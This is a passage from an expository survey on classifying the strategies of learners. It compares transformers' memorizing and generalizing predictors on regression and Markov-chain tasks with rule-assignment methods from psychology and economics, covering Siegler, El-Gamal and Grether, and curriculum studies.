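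The middle of such a path is far from the training tasks at both ends. With 32 training tasks, the transformer's error matched dMMSE's along the whole path and was well above ridge's in the middle. With 1,024 tasks, its error in the middle was lower than dMMSE's but higher than ridge's, and with 32,768 it was as low as ridge's. These loss comparisons are weaker evidence of a match than Δ, but they show where between the training tasks the change occurs.

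Wurgaft and colleagues isolate memorization differently in their classification task. A model can normally find the matching item earlier in the sequence and copy its label, but one of their tests uses sequences with no match, so the model has to get the label from what it stored during training.

A match on one kind of input may not extend to others. Pathak and colleagues multiplied all the input numbers by a constant, which leaves the posterior mean optimal because the tasks and the noise don't change. Their transformers tolerated factors of 0.33, 0.5 and 2 to some extent, but not much larger ones. The equation for extra loss implies that their predictions moved away from the posterior mean on the larger inputs. The transformers matched the posterior mean over roughly the range of numbers in their training data, so a test confined to that range would have missed the difference.

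### Shuffling the sequence

The measures described so far all require the candidates' outputs. Park and colleagues also devised two tests that don't use the candidates' formulas. One checks whether the model uses the order of the symbols, and the other checks whether it relies on the chains it saw in training.

Both tests begin by estimating the transition table implied by the model's predictions. For each chain, the researchers draw ten sequences of 400 symbols, each ending in a different one of the ten symbols. The model's predictions for these sequences become the ten rows of the table. The researchers measure the table's error by computing the KL divergence between each row and the corresponding row of the true table, giving more weight to symbols the chain visits more often.

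The shuffle test has four steps:

1. Draw sequences from a training chain, estimate the model's table and measure its error.

2. Put the symbols of each sequence in random order, which leaves their frequencies unchanged but destroys the information about which symbol tends to follow which. Estimate the table again and measure the new error.

3. Subtract the first error from the second.

4. Divide the result by the error of a predictor that knows the chain's long-run symbol frequencies and nothing else. Average this ratio over many samples, and clip it to between 0 and 1.

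A model that uses only symbol frequencies scores about 0, because shuffling doesn't affect it. A score of 1 means that shuffling worsens the model's predictions at least as much as losing all information about transitions would worsen a perfect predictor's.

The two-symbol chains from the previous section, one usually switching and the other usually repeating, show why the test works. The sequence A B A B A B A comes from the switching chain, and A A B B B A A is one way of shuffling it. The four candidates give these probabilities that B comes next:

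| Predictor | A B A B A B A | A A B B B A A |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Mem | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1-Gen | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2-Mem | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 2-Gen | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The single-symbol predictors don't change. 2-Gen moves from 0.80 to 0.40 because B follows A less often in the shuffled sequence. 2-Mem changes most because the shuffled sequence has more repeats than switches and the evidence now favors the wrong stored chain. Its error rises by more than three times the error of the frequency predictor, so the score needs clipping in cases like this.

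A high score shows only that the model is sensitive to order, which could also come from patterns longer than pairs. This distinction would matter a great deal in ordinary text, but it hardly matters for these chains, because the next symbol depends only on the current one and, as Gibson and colleagues point out, a network gains nothing from longer patterns.

### Comparing outputs with seen and fresh tables

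The second test measures whether the model's predictions are biased toward the chains in its training set. Park and colleagues first draw a fresh set of random transition tables, the same size as the training set. They then choose a new chain that belongs to neither set, give the model sequences from it and estimate the model's table as before. Finally, they find the table in each set that is closest to the model's and compute

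proximity = 1 − (KL to the nearest training table) ÷ (KL to the nearest fresh table)

They average this over many samples and clip the result to between 0 and 1.

If the model has no bias toward its training chains, the nearest table is equally likely to be in either set. The ratio is then about 1 on average, and the proximity is about 0. If the model exactly reproduces one of its training tables, the distance to that table is 0 and the proximity is 1. The two sets must be the same size because a larger set would tend to contain a closer table by chance.

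Suppose the new chain in the two-symbol example switches 60% of the time. After a long sequence, 2-Mem still puts the chance of a switch at 0.90, because the stored switching chain fits better than the stored repeating one. This prediction matches a training table, so 2-Mem scores 1. 2-Gen approaches the true value of 0.60, which is unrelated to either stored chain. In a single sample, 2-Gen could still be closer to a training table than to any fresh one, so the test must average over many chains.

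A low proximity score is harder to interpret than a high one. The score is 1 only when the model's output matches one stored table, but a memorizing predictor outputs an average of several tables when several chains remain plausible. That average may be no closer to any one training table than to a fresh one. This is most likely for 1-Mem with many training chains, because the average of their tables is nearly uniform. The test may therefore fail to separate 1-Mem from 1-Gen in the same cases where the direct distances fail.

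Together, the two scores sort models into four groups, one for each candidate algorithm, according to whether a model uses order and whether it relies on the training chains. Park and colleagues confirmed this grouping by computing the KL divergence between each model's predictions and those of all four candidates. The two tests can also detect sensitivity to order or a bias toward the training chains in a model that matches none of the four.

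## Assigning one strategy to a learner that makes errors

The measures in the previous section compare numbers, such as an estimate or a probability for every symbol. Sometimes a researcher has only choices, such as a child's answers to some puzzles or a language model's picks between A and B. Learners also make mistakes. A child who compares weights will sometimes miscount them, and if a match had to be perfect, one wrong answer would rule out the right strategy. Researchers therefore have to decide how many mismatches to attribute to error and when a different strategy explains the choices better. Psychologists were working on this problem decades before transformers existed.

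### Siegler's four rules

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Robert Siegler studied how children reason about a balance scale, a beam with evenly spaced pegs on either side of its pivot. The experimenter puts weights on one peg on each side and holds the beam still, and the child predicts whether it will tip left, tip right or balance. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the pivot and compare the products. McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, describe the four rules that Siegler proposed:

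- Rule I: compare the weights and ignore the distances.
- Rule II: compare the weights, and use the distances only if the weights are equal.
- Rule III: use both weight and distance, but guess if one side has more weight and the other has more distance.
- Rule IV: multiply weight by distance.

Siegler's test had 24 problems, four of each of six types, and each rule gives a different pattern of correct answers across the types:

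| Problem type | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance (same weight, same distance) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weight (only the weights differ) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance (only the distances differ) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conflict, heavier side goes down | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Conflict, more distant side goes down | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
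| Conflict, scale balances | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |

For example, suppose one side has three weights at distance 2 and the other side has two weights at distance 4. The products are 6 and 8, so the side with two weights goes down. A child using Rule I or II picks the side with three weights, and a child using Rule III guesses.

The total score would hide much of this pattern, because Rules II and III both give 16 correct answers out of 24 on average. A child who moves from Rule II to Rule III even gets worse at one type of problem, because the child starts guessing where comparing weights had happened to give the right answer.

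Siegler assigned a child to a rule if fewer than four of the child's 24 answers departed from it. About 90% of the children fitted one of the four rules. Children up to about 6 or 7 typically answered as if distance didn't matter, while college students mostly used Rule III or IV.

McClelland and Jenkins describe a small neural network trained on the same kind of problem. It has one output for each side of the scale. If one output exceeded the other by more than 0.333, they counted this as a prediction that the side with the higher output would go down. They report that the network reproduced the essence of Siegler's findings. They designed the network to process weight and distance separately at first, which they say turned out to be critical.

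The weak point of Siegler's method is the cutoff of four mismatches. Rules I and II differ only on the four distance problems. A child who uses distance on two of those and ignores it on the other two has two mismatches with each rule, so qualifies for both. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007), in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, note that any particular cutoff is hard to justify. Later researchers avoided choosing one by using latent class analysis, which groups people statistically by their patterns of answers. This analysis also revealed further rules.

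### An error rate and a penalty for extra rules

In *Are People Bayesian?*, El-Gamal and Grether (1995) estimated people's error rate from the data instead of fixing a cutoff. Their experiment used two cages of balls marked N or G. Cage A held four N's and two G's, and cage B held three of each. The experimenters picked a cage at random, with a known probability of 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 for A, and drew six balls from it, replacing each one. The participants saw the six results and said which cage they thought the balls came from. They got no feedback until the end, which limited how much they could learn during the experiment. In all, 257 students at four California colleges made 4,520 decisions.

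A sample with n balls marked N is 2ⁿ × 64/729 times as likely under cage A as under cage B. That ratio is 0.70 for three N's and 1.40 for four, so with even priors, A becomes the better choice at four N's. A prior of 1/3 for A halves the odds, and A becomes the better choice at five N's. A prior of 2/3 doubles the odds, and A becomes the better choice at three.

El-Gamal and Grether write this rule as 432, meaning that a person chooses A if the number of N's is above 4 when the prior for A is 1/3, above 3 when it is 1/2, and above 2 when it is 2/3. Of the 512 rules of this form that they considered, two others turned out to matter. Rule 333 ignores the prior, an error psychologists call the representativeness heuristic. Rule 531 gives the prior too much weight, which psychologists call conservatism.

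The model assumes that each person follows one rule throughout, but picks a cage at random with probability ε. Half of the random picks agree with the rule by luck, so the lapse rate, the share of decisions that depart from the rule, is ε/2. If x of a person's t decisions agree with a rule, the likelihood of those decisions is

(1 − ε/2)ˣ × (ε/2)ᵗ⁻ˣ

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a set of k rules and a value of ε, and compute the likelihood of each person's decisions under every rule in the set.

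2. Assign each person to the rule with the highest likelihood, which is the one with the fewest mismatches.

3. Multiply the likelihoods across people, and find the set of k rules and the value of ε that make the product largest.

4. Repeat with more rules, and subtract a penalty from the logarithm of the likelihood each time.

Without the penalty, the best fit would be to give everyone a personal rule. El-Gamal and Grether derive their penalty from a Bayesian prior. Each rule costs log 512, because there are 512 to choose from, plus log 2, because the prior halves with each added rule. Each person also costs log k, for the choice among k rules. The scores for all 257 students show how the penalty works:

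| Rules allowed | Best rules | People assigned | Log-likelihood | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 432 | 257 | −2,198 | 7 | −2,205 |
| 2 | 432, 333 | 162, 95 | −1,917 | 192 | −2,109 |
| 3 | 432, 333, 531 | 120, 93, 44 | −1,819 | 303 | −2,122 |

Adding a second rule raises the log-likelihood by 281 and the penalty by only 185. Adding a third raises the log-likelihood by 98 but the penalty by 111, so the procedure stops at two rules. Bayes' rule was the most common overall, followed by neglect of the prior and then overweighting of the prior, which usually didn't improve the fit enough to offset the added penalty. El-Gamal and Grether conclude that Bayes' rule is the most likely single description of the people in these experiments, though not all of them are Bayesian.

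An earlier version of their paper, *Uncovering Behavioral Strategies* (1993), gives a typical error rate of 20%. In the 1995 results for all students, ε is 0.30 with two rules, so about 15% of decisions departed from the student's assigned rule. Students who could win $10 for a correct answer chose at random less often than those paid a flat fee (ε of 0.26 against 0.35).

Individual assignments are less certain than the overall ranking. Rules 432 and 333 give different answers only for four N's with a prior of 1/3 and three N's with a prior of 2/3, so only 1,025 of the 4,520 decisions can help tell them apart. El-Gamal and Grether simulated people who used Bayes' rule with an ε of 0.3 and made about as many decisions as the real students. The procedure assigned around 15% of them to one of the other two rules. The procedure also makes people look more consistent than they are, because it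 assigns each person the rule that leaves the fewest errors.

### When errors depend on the evidence

A constant error rate implies that people err as often on obvious decisions as on close ones, but in El-Gamal and Grether's data they seem to err more often on close ones. With even priors and four N's, rules 432, 333 and 531 all choose cage A, which has a probability of only 58%, and 21% of the students' decisions were for B. With a prior of 2/3 and five N's, the three rules again choose A, but its probability is 85%, and only about 4% of decisions were for B.

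*Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the data from 221 of these students and found that the model with a constant error rate fitted badly, particularly in the easy cases. Its new model estimates how much weight people gave to the prior and to the sample, instead of using a list of rules. It also makes a person more likely to choose A the more probable A seems. When each model used a single set of four fitted numbers for everyone, the new model fitted better, with a log-likelihood of −1,773 against −1,952 for the old one.

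Under the more flexible model, very different beliefs can lead to almost the same choices. Someone with roughly accurate beliefs who chooses noisily can look just like someone whose beliefs barely move from 50% but who acts consistently on tiny differences. Mu and colleagues therefore trust their estimates of how people choose more than their estimates of what people believe.

They also gave this kind of problem to three ChatGPT models, all since superseded. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, to stand in for differences between people. They compared the models with 79 students at the University of Wisconsin:

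| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that agree with Bayes' rule | 59.4% | 77.7% | 85.5% | 81.9% |
| Efficiency | 84.9% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Distinct types found | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Efficiency is the expected number of correct choices as a share of what a perfect Bayesian would get. It is higher than the rate of agreement because most departures from Bayes' rule were in close cases, where a wrong choice lowers the expected number only slightly. In their written reasoning, GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior, while GPT-4 generally used Bayes' rule but made algebra mistakes.

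GPT-3.5 also differed from the model in a way that no weights could capture. Stronger evidence for A didn't always make GPT-3.5 more likely to choose A, and the fitted model predicted its choices poorly when the researchers changed the cages and the number of draws. The three versions are separate products, not checkpoints from one training run, so the improvement doesn't show a single model switching strategies.

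Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, likewise describe learners by how they depart from an ideal Bayesian. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three 50% of the time. A player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one. The fitted model starts from the exact posterior and adjusts it with a few parameters for whether early or late evidence counts for more, how sharply the player favors the likeliest button, any preference for particular buttons, the tendency to repeat the last choice, and how well the player avoids unavailable buttons.

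Unlike a lapse rate, a sharpness κ above zero makes errors rarer as the evidence becomes clearer. If memory is perfect and the player has no favorite button, the probability of naming a button is proportional to its posterior raised to the power κ. Suppose the posterior is 0.6 for one button and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for the others. The player names the most likely button 25% of the time if κ = 0, 60% if κ = 1 and 96% if κ = 3.

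People found the biased button in about 61% of games, compared with 67.8% for an optimal player. Guiomar and colleagues also tested eight language models at low and high reasoning effort. More reasoning brought the models' memory closer to perfect and improved their final choices. The loss in success rate from poor final answers fell by 10.9 percentage points, while the loss from trying the wrong buttons fell by only 3.0. The fitted model predicted new choices better than a baseline built from each player's overall choice frequencies, for every group of people and every language model tested. The memory estimate is unreliable for players who choose almost at random, because their choices hardly depend on the evidence.

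### Rules and exceptions in people and networks

Fitting departures from an ideal works well when learners differ by degree, but a list of fixed strategies is easier to interpret when they might follow different kinds of rules. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such a list to follow 207 people and 207 neural networks as they learned the same task.

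The participants sorted cartoon bugs into "good" and "bad". The wings, body pattern and antennae each had two versions, which made eight different bugs. Sorting by one feature gave the right answer for six of them and the wrong answer for the other two, the exceptions. Everyone completed five blocks of 48 trials with feedback, then a test without feedback in which each bug appeared twice.

Rubruck and colleagues varied the order of training. With no curriculum, exceptions made up 25% of every block. In the simple-to-complex curriculum, their share rose in equal steps from zero in the first block to 50% in the last. The complex-to-simple curriculum ran the same blocks in reverse. The total number of exceptions was the same in all three conditions. Each network had 32 units in its middle layer and trained on the sequence of bugs that one of the human participants had seen.

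For every person and block, the researchers compared the answers with nine fixed policies:

- the simple rule;
- the rule with its two exceptions, which is the correct policy;
- the simple rule reversed;
- four policies that use one of the two irrelevant features, in either direction;
- two policies that always give the same answer.

The tenth candidate was random responding, which gave each answer a probability of 0.5. The lapse rate for each fixed policy was the observed share of mismatches, capped at 0.5.

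Suppose a block has 36 ordinary bugs and 12 exceptions. A person sorts 33 of the ordinary bugs correctly, but gets 3 of the exceptions right and sorts the other 9 by the simple rule. The simple rule then has 6 mismatches, the 3 ordinary errors and the 3 exceptions sorted correctly. Its lapse rate is 6/48, or 0.125, and its likelihood is 0.875⁴² × 0.125⁶. The rule with exceptions has 12 mismatches, which gives a lapse rate of 0.25 and a likelihood of 0.75³⁶ × 0.25¹². Without a lapse rate, both likelihoods would be zero.

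Rubruck and colleagues compare the candidates by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + (number of fitted parameters) × log(number of trials)

The lowest BIC wins. El-Gamal and Grether had mentioned the same criterion, under the name of the statistician Schwarz, before choosing a penalty of their own. A fixed policy has one fitted parameter, the lapse rate, so its penalty in a block of 48 trials is log 48, or 3.87. Random responding has none. The example gives:

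| Candidate | Lapse rate | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 0.125 | −18.1 | 40.0 |
| Rule with exceptions | 0.25 | −27.0 | 57.9 |
| Random responding | none | −33.3 | 66.5 |

The simple rule wins clearly, since the answers are about 7,400 times as likely under it as under the rule with exceptions.

Each of the nine policies has the same penalty, so the one with the fewest mismatches always scores best among them. The penalty matters only when a policy is compared with random responding. In a block of 48, a fixed policy scores better than random responding with up to 17 mismatches, but worse with 18. If random responding had the same penalty, a policy with 23 mismatches would still score better, although pure guessing produces 24 on average. Leaving random responding unpenalized therefore means that ambiguous blocks are labeled "random" instead of being assigned a weakly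 supported rule.

This precaution doesn't stop every accidental match. A person who guessed throughout a block would have about a 3% chance of 17 or fewer mismatches with any one policy. With nine policies, the chance that at least one fits better than random responding is more than one in five. In most of these accidental matches, the person would be labeled as following an irrelevant feature or giving a constant answer, so the two main strategies would be affected much less.

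### Blocks that cannot be classified

The simple rule and the rule with exceptions give the same answers for ordinary bugs, so in a block with no exceptions they have the same mismatches and the same BIC, whatever the person does. Rubruck and colleagues therefore don't classify the first block of the simple-to-complex curriculum or the last block of the complex-to-simple one. A block of only exceptions would not work either, because the correct policy would give the same answers as the reversed rule.

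A block can contain both kinds of bug and still give an unreliable label. Only four of the final test's 16 trials show exceptions. Someone who gets every ordinary bug and two of the exceptions right has two mismatches with each main strategy, so the strategies tie. The researchers acknowledge that the labels for the test are based on less data than the labels for the training blocks.

Reaction times provide a check on the labels that doesn't depend on the answers. People labeled as following the rule with exceptions slowed down on the exceptions more than people with any other label, as expected if they were recalling special cases. This supports the labels at the group level.

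### Shares under each curriculum

The order of training had a large effect on which strategy people followed at the test, and the networks showed the same ranking:

| Curriculum | People: simple rule | People: rule with exceptions | Networks: simple rule | Networks: rule with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-to-complex | 22.2% | 65.3% | 19.4% | 51.4% |
| None | 30.2% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 41.3% |
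| Complex-to-simple | 56.9% | 19.4% | 58.3% | 29.2% |

With no curriculum, the share of people following the simple rule peaked at 47.6% in the third block, when 25.4% followed the rule with exceptions. In the simple-to-complex curriculum, 87.5% followed the simple rule in the second block. The share following the rule with exceptions then rose from 6.9% to 70.8% by the fifth block. In the complex-to-simple curriculum, the share following the simple rule rose from 1.4% in the first block to 36.1% in the fourth, as exceptions became rarer.

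Labels for each block also show who changed strategy. With no curriculum, people following the simple rule adopted the exceptions by the next block 30.4% of the time, compared with 11.5% for people in other states. The simple-to-complex curriculum raised the first figure to 39.0%. Under that curriculum, 94.8% of people following the correct strategy still followed it in the next block, compared with 79.7% with no curriculum and 65.5% with the complex-to-simple curriculum.

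In a second experiment, 1,027 people first learned to sort a different set of bugs, either by one feature or by a combination of two. The simple-to-complex curriculum raised the share of people who, in the last block, followed the rule with exceptions from 41.7% to 78.8% among those who began with one feature, and from 51.4% to 73.4% among those who began with two. Rubruck and colleagues take this as evidence that the curriculum helps people unlearn an overly simple approach.

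### How close the networks came to people

A network outputs probabilities, so the researchers had to turn these into choices before classifying it in the same way. They sampled answers from the probabilities and replaced 30% of the answers with random picks, the rate that best reproduced people's average accuracy. They had also chosen the learning rate and the amount of noise inside the networks to fit that accuracy. These choices built in some resemblance between people and networks, although the researchers didn't tune anything to match the strategy labels.

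To measure the resemblance, they grouped the candidates under five labels: simple rule, rule with exceptions, other single-feature rule, constant answer and random. For each curriculum and block, and for the test, they took the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of networks with each label. These differences averaged 0.091.

They then shuffled the 207 networks among the three curricula 5,000 times and repeated the calculation each time. The shuffled results averaged 0.120, with 95% between 0.112 and 0.128, and none was as low as 0.091. The networks therefore resembled the people who had the same curriculum more than chance would explain. But the chance value comes from networks that had learned the same task in a different order, so it is a strict baseline for testing the effect of the curriculum and of little use for judging how close the match is overall.

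An average difference of 0.091 across five labels means about 23% of the people would need a different label for the two distributions to agree. After shuffling, about 30% would. The test also compares groups, so a network could follow a different strategy from the person whose trials it saw without changing the result.

The networks' apparent use of the simple rule may also have been temporary. Rubruck and colleagues retrained every network with an extra block in which 25% of the trials were exceptions. The advantage of the simple-to-complex curriculum on exceptions shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points. The disadvantage of the complex-to-simple curriculum disappeared, which suggests that many networks trained on that curriculum had followed the simple rule at the test because their latest training trials contained no exceptions.

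## How the best match changes during training

Researchers can turn the distances for every checkpoint into a map, with training steps along one axis and the number of training tasks along the other. Each point gets the color of the candidate predictor that best describes the model there. Park and colleagues call each region an algorithmic phase, which they define as a continuous range of training conditions in which one predefined algorithm accounts for the model's behavior. The length of the test sequence is one of those conditions, so a map applies only to the length used to make it.

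Each row of the map shows a single model changing as it trains. Comparing rows at the same step is harder, because models with more tasks have practiced each task less. In the main regression runs by Raventós and colleagues, which used 128 million training sequences, a model with 64 tasks saw about 2 million sequences per task, but a model with 32,768 tasks saw only about 3,900. A model with many tasks might therefore resemble the generalizing predictor because it has many tasks, or because it has not yet seen enough of each one to memorize it. Much of the disagreement about these maps arises because those explanations are hard to tell apart.

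### Thresholds in linear regression

Wurgaft and colleagues credit Raventós and colleagues with making the effect of task diversity widely known in 2023, though Kirsch and colleagues had already shown it with scrambled images of digits. Raventós and colleagues' main regression model, which they call "base", had eight layers.

With up to about 64 tasks, the base model's loss closely tracked that of dMMSE, the memorizing predictor. With more tasks, its loss moved gradually toward that of ridge regression, the generalizing predictor. Because this gradual change had no obvious boundary, the researchers tested the effect of extra training data. They kept the number of steps fixed and raised the number of sequences in each step from 256 to 512 and then 1,024.

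Doubling the batch size gives the model more data about the same tasks, which should favor memorizing them. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, it moved the model's predictions away from ridge. With 32,768 tasks or more, it moved them closer to ridge on both training and new tasks. The threshold therefore lies between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Doubling the number of steps instead gave the same range.

A smaller, four-layer model had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Raventós and colleagues trained this model for up to 2 million steps to see when it came closest to ridge. With up to 1,024 tasks, its distance to ridge mostly fell to a minimum and then rose as the model approached dMMSE. The time to reach the minimum grew roughly as the 0.47 power of the number of tasks, so with four times as many tasks, the minimum came about twice as late. Above 1,024 tasks, the distance was still falling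 when training stopped.

The threshold also depends on the problem and the model. It was roughly 16,000 tasks with 8 coefficients, 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32. This growth is slow compared with the exponential rise in the number of tasks needed to cover the space. Adding layers or widening the small model raised its threshold, while widening the base model made no difference. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, lowered the threshold but made the models' predictions worse.

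### Transient generalization

Researchers call it transient generalization when a model first behaves like the generalizing predictor and later like the memorizing one. Carroll and colleagues studied this in detail in regression, and they credit Panwar and colleagues with observing it there first. Like Raventós and colleagues, they used eight coefficients and 16 examples. Their main model had only two layers, both wide, with 2.65 million weights, and they trained it for 150,000 steps.

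They built their task lists so that each longer list contained all the shorter ones. Every model had therefore trained on the first task, and the researchers could compare all the models on sequences from that task. The outcome depended on the length of the list:

| Number of tasks | Loss on new tasks during training | Nearest predictor at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Lowest within the first 40 steps | dMMSE |
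| 6 or 8 | Dips partway toward ridge's loss, then rises | dMMSE |
| 16 to 128 | Falls toward ridge's loss, then rises to dMMSE's | dMMSE |
| 182 or 256 | Falls, then rises partway | Between the two |
| 362 or more | Falls toward ridge's loss without a clear return | Ridge |

The training loss of the models with 182 and 256 tasks was still falling very slowly at the last step, so "between the two" describes where they were when training stopped, and they might have settled elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues used one random seed for this set of models, and the results for these two might differ with another seed.

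The more tasks a model was trained on, the later it began to lose its ability on new ones. The loss on new tasks was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 tasks, step 14,700 with 128 and step 29,700 with 256. With 16 times as many tasks, the minimum therefore came about 12 times later. It would have come less than 4 times later if the step had grown as the number of tasks to the power 0.47, as Raventós and colleagues found. The delay appears in both studies, but the exponent evidently depends on the model and how it is trained.

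Transient generalization occurs in regression, ball-drawing and classification problems. Wurgaft and colleagues illustrate it with 64 regression tasks, 256 urns in the ball-drawing problem and 512 classification items. They made 72 maps, each with 11 training runs, varying sequence length, task complexity and network size across the maps. In classification, often only one or two runs per map showed the effect, so a study that tried just a few levels of diversity could easily have missed it.

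The change counts as complete when the relative distance passes 0.5, which happens well after the loss on new tasks starts to rise. A model can therefore get worse at new tasks while the generalizing predictor still describes it better.

### Three runs with Markov chains

For Markov chains, the maps by Park and colleagues have four phases, one for each candidate: 1-Mem, 2-Mem, 1-Gen and 2-Gen, where 1 stands for single symbols and 2 for pairs. Gibson and colleagues reproduced the four phases in a similar two-layer transformer. They also describe how a model passes from one phase to another when trained on few, an intermediate number of, or many chains.

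When trained on few chains, the model starts close to 1-Gen. The training loss soon plateaus near the loss of 1-Mem, and the model then moves gradually to 2-Mem. It never reaches 2-Gen and does poorly on new chains.

With many chains, the model again starts near 1-Gen and stays there for some time. Its loss then drops abruptly to the level of 2-Gen and remains there for the rest of the run. If there are enough chains for the drop to happen, it comes after about the same number of steps regardless of how many there are.

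With an intermediate number of chains, the model starts near 1-Gen and drops abruptly to 2-Gen, as it does with many chains. But its training loss then keeps falling slowly, below that of 2-Gen and toward that of 2-Mem, while its loss on new chains rises. Park and colleagues saw this with 128 chains, where the model's error fell on both training and new chains at around step 600, then rose again on the new chains only.

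The opening stage is the least certain part of this account. Park and colleagues describe models with intermediate diversity as starting with retrieval, which would make 1-Mem the first match instead of 1-Gen. With this many chains, though, the two single-symbol predictors give similar outputs, so the label may depend on the test used. When Park and colleagues fitted a blend of all four candidates to a model trained on 64 chains, 1-Gen had the largest share at the start.

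The change from the 1-Gen phase to the 2-Gen phase is sudden, while the changes from 1-Mem to 2-Mem and from 2-Gen to 2-Mem are slow. During a slow change, a model can spend thousands of steps at some distance from both candidates, and naming the nearer one then describes it poorly.

### The lower boundary and model width

Gibson and colleagues put the boundary between models that never reach 2-Gen and models that do at about 94 chains. They located it using the second-layer attention pattern that marks the 2-Gen phase, not by comparing outputs. They counted a model as having reached 2-Gen if their measure of this pattern rose above 0.45 at any point in training.

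Near the boundary, the result depended on chance. In 64 runs with 94 chains and different random seeds, some models switched to 2-Gen early, and others had still not switched after 50,000 steps. The odds therefore shift from one outcome to the other at a diversity of 94 chains, but a single run with 80 or 110 chains could have either outcome.

Park and colleagues found a similar boundary, at around 64 chains, in their standard model. In a model four times as wide, 2-Gen appeared only with 1,024 chains or more. They saw no reason why a wider network couldn't carry out 2-Gen, and concluded that the two memorizing strategies develop relatively faster in a bigger model and so prevent 2-Gen from taking over.

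Park and colleagues gave every model the same estimated amount of computation, which complicates the comparison. The wider model needs more computation per sequence, so it trained on fewer sequences. Wurgaft and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed and also found more memorization when they widened part of the network, so the shorter training is less likely to explain the result for Markov chains.

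Three other changes altered the map:

- With two symbols instead of ten, the model hardly ever reached the 2-Gen phase, even with 2,048 chains. A two-symbol chain needs only two numbers to describe it, compared with 90 for a ten-symbol chain, so storing one is easy. But 2,048 such chains are also packed so closely together that 2-Mem and 2-Gen probably give almost the same predictions, which makes it harder to say which one the model is following.
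- When each input symbol also identified the symbol before it, the 1-Mem phase disappeared. The model could then count pairs directly and had no reason to go through a stage based on single symbols.
- With a different method of marking each symbol's position, 2-Gen appeared much later. In a run with 128 chains, 1-Mem described the model for a long time before either of the pair-based strategies took over.

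A map of phases is therefore specific to an architecture and a way of presenting the data. The last example especially casts doubt on applying a boundary from one study to another, because the chains and the model's size had not changed.

### Comparing the boundaries

The reported boundaries range from 64 tasks to more than 16,000, partly because the researchers were measuring different changes:

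| Study | Problem and model | Number of tasks | What changes at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | Regression, eight layers | 16,384 to 32,768 | Extra data starts to move the model toward ridge |
| Raventós and colleagues | Regression, four layers | 2,048 to 4,096 | Extra data starts to move the model toward ridge |
| Carroll and colleagues | Regression, two wide layers | 128 to 362 | The final model resembles ridge instead of dMMSE |
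| Park and colleagues | Markov chains, two layers | About 64 | 2-Gen appears during training |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains, two layers | About 94 | 2-Gen appears during training |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains, two layers | About 7,000 | 2-Gen would no longer give way to 2-Mem |

The two regression studies appear to disagree by a factor of about 100, although both used eight coefficients and a similar total number of training sequences. Their models differ in depth and width, and Carroll and colleagues warn that some of the results are not directly comparable. The studies also use different criteria. Carroll and colleagues classify a model by where it ends up, and by that criterion the base model of Raventós and colleagues had already begun to leave dMMSE at around 64 tasks. Raventós and colleagues use the direction a model moves as it gets more data. A model can be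 much closer to ridge than to dMMSE and still be moving away from ridge.

A boundary based on the final model also depends on when training stops. If the models with 182 and 256 tasks had trained for longer and reached dMMSE, Carroll and colleagues' range would have started at 256 tasks instead of 128. Only a boundary above which models never memorize would not depend on how long training lasts, and researchers dispute whether one exists.

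### Does generalization last?

Raventós and colleagues argue that the match to ridge regression lasts through longer training when the number of training tasks is above their threshold. In the small model, the distance to ridge fell throughout training, even over 2 million steps. The learning curves were very similar to those of a model trained on unlimited tasks, which has no fixed list of tasks to memorize.

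They also compared the finished models by moving in a straight line from one model's weights to another's and measuring the training loss along the way. Between a model trained on many tasks and one trained on unlimited tasks, the loss did not rise much. For models trained on fewer than 8,192 tasks, it rose sharply. This suggests that the models trained on many tasks had reached much the same solution as the model trained on unlimited tasks, and were not simply at an early stage of slow memorization.

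But we can't tell from any of these results whether a model will never memorize or would start after 2 million steps. The training schedule adds to the uncertainty, because the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in each step, rose during the first half of training and fell during the second. By the end, the model could barely move in any direction. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge both limits. However, their low-diversity models did turn away from ridge under the same kind of schedule, so the schedule does not prevent memorization altogether.

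Wurgaft and colleagues argue that high-diversity models get closer to the memorizing predictor (dMMSE) as well as the generalizing one (ridge). They trained regression models on 256 and 512 tasks for 100,000 steps, and the models generalized well throughout. The distance to ridge fell, as Raventós and colleagues would have predicted, but the distance to dMMSE fell faster, so the relative distance rose slowly toward the memorizing end.

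Both distances can fall at once because a model usually starts off the line between the candidates. Suppose the candidates are 1 unit apart, and a model is 0.5 from the generalizing predictor and 1.2 from the memorizing one. Its relative distance is 0.15. Later the distances fall to 0.4 and 0.9, and the relative distance rises to 0.25. The model is closer to the generalizing predictor than before, and it is still more than twice as far from the memorizing predictor as from the generalizing one.

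Such a rise doesn't have to continue until the model memorizes. If the distance satisfies the triangle inequality, the distances to the two candidates must add up to at least the gap between them. Once the model reaches the line where they add up to exactly that gap, it can approach the memorizing predictor only by moving away from the generalizing one. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the drift before that point, when the model could still get closer to dMMSE without moving away from ridge. They think the models would probably leave ridge eventually, perhaps after very long training, but they are extrapolating from the trend.

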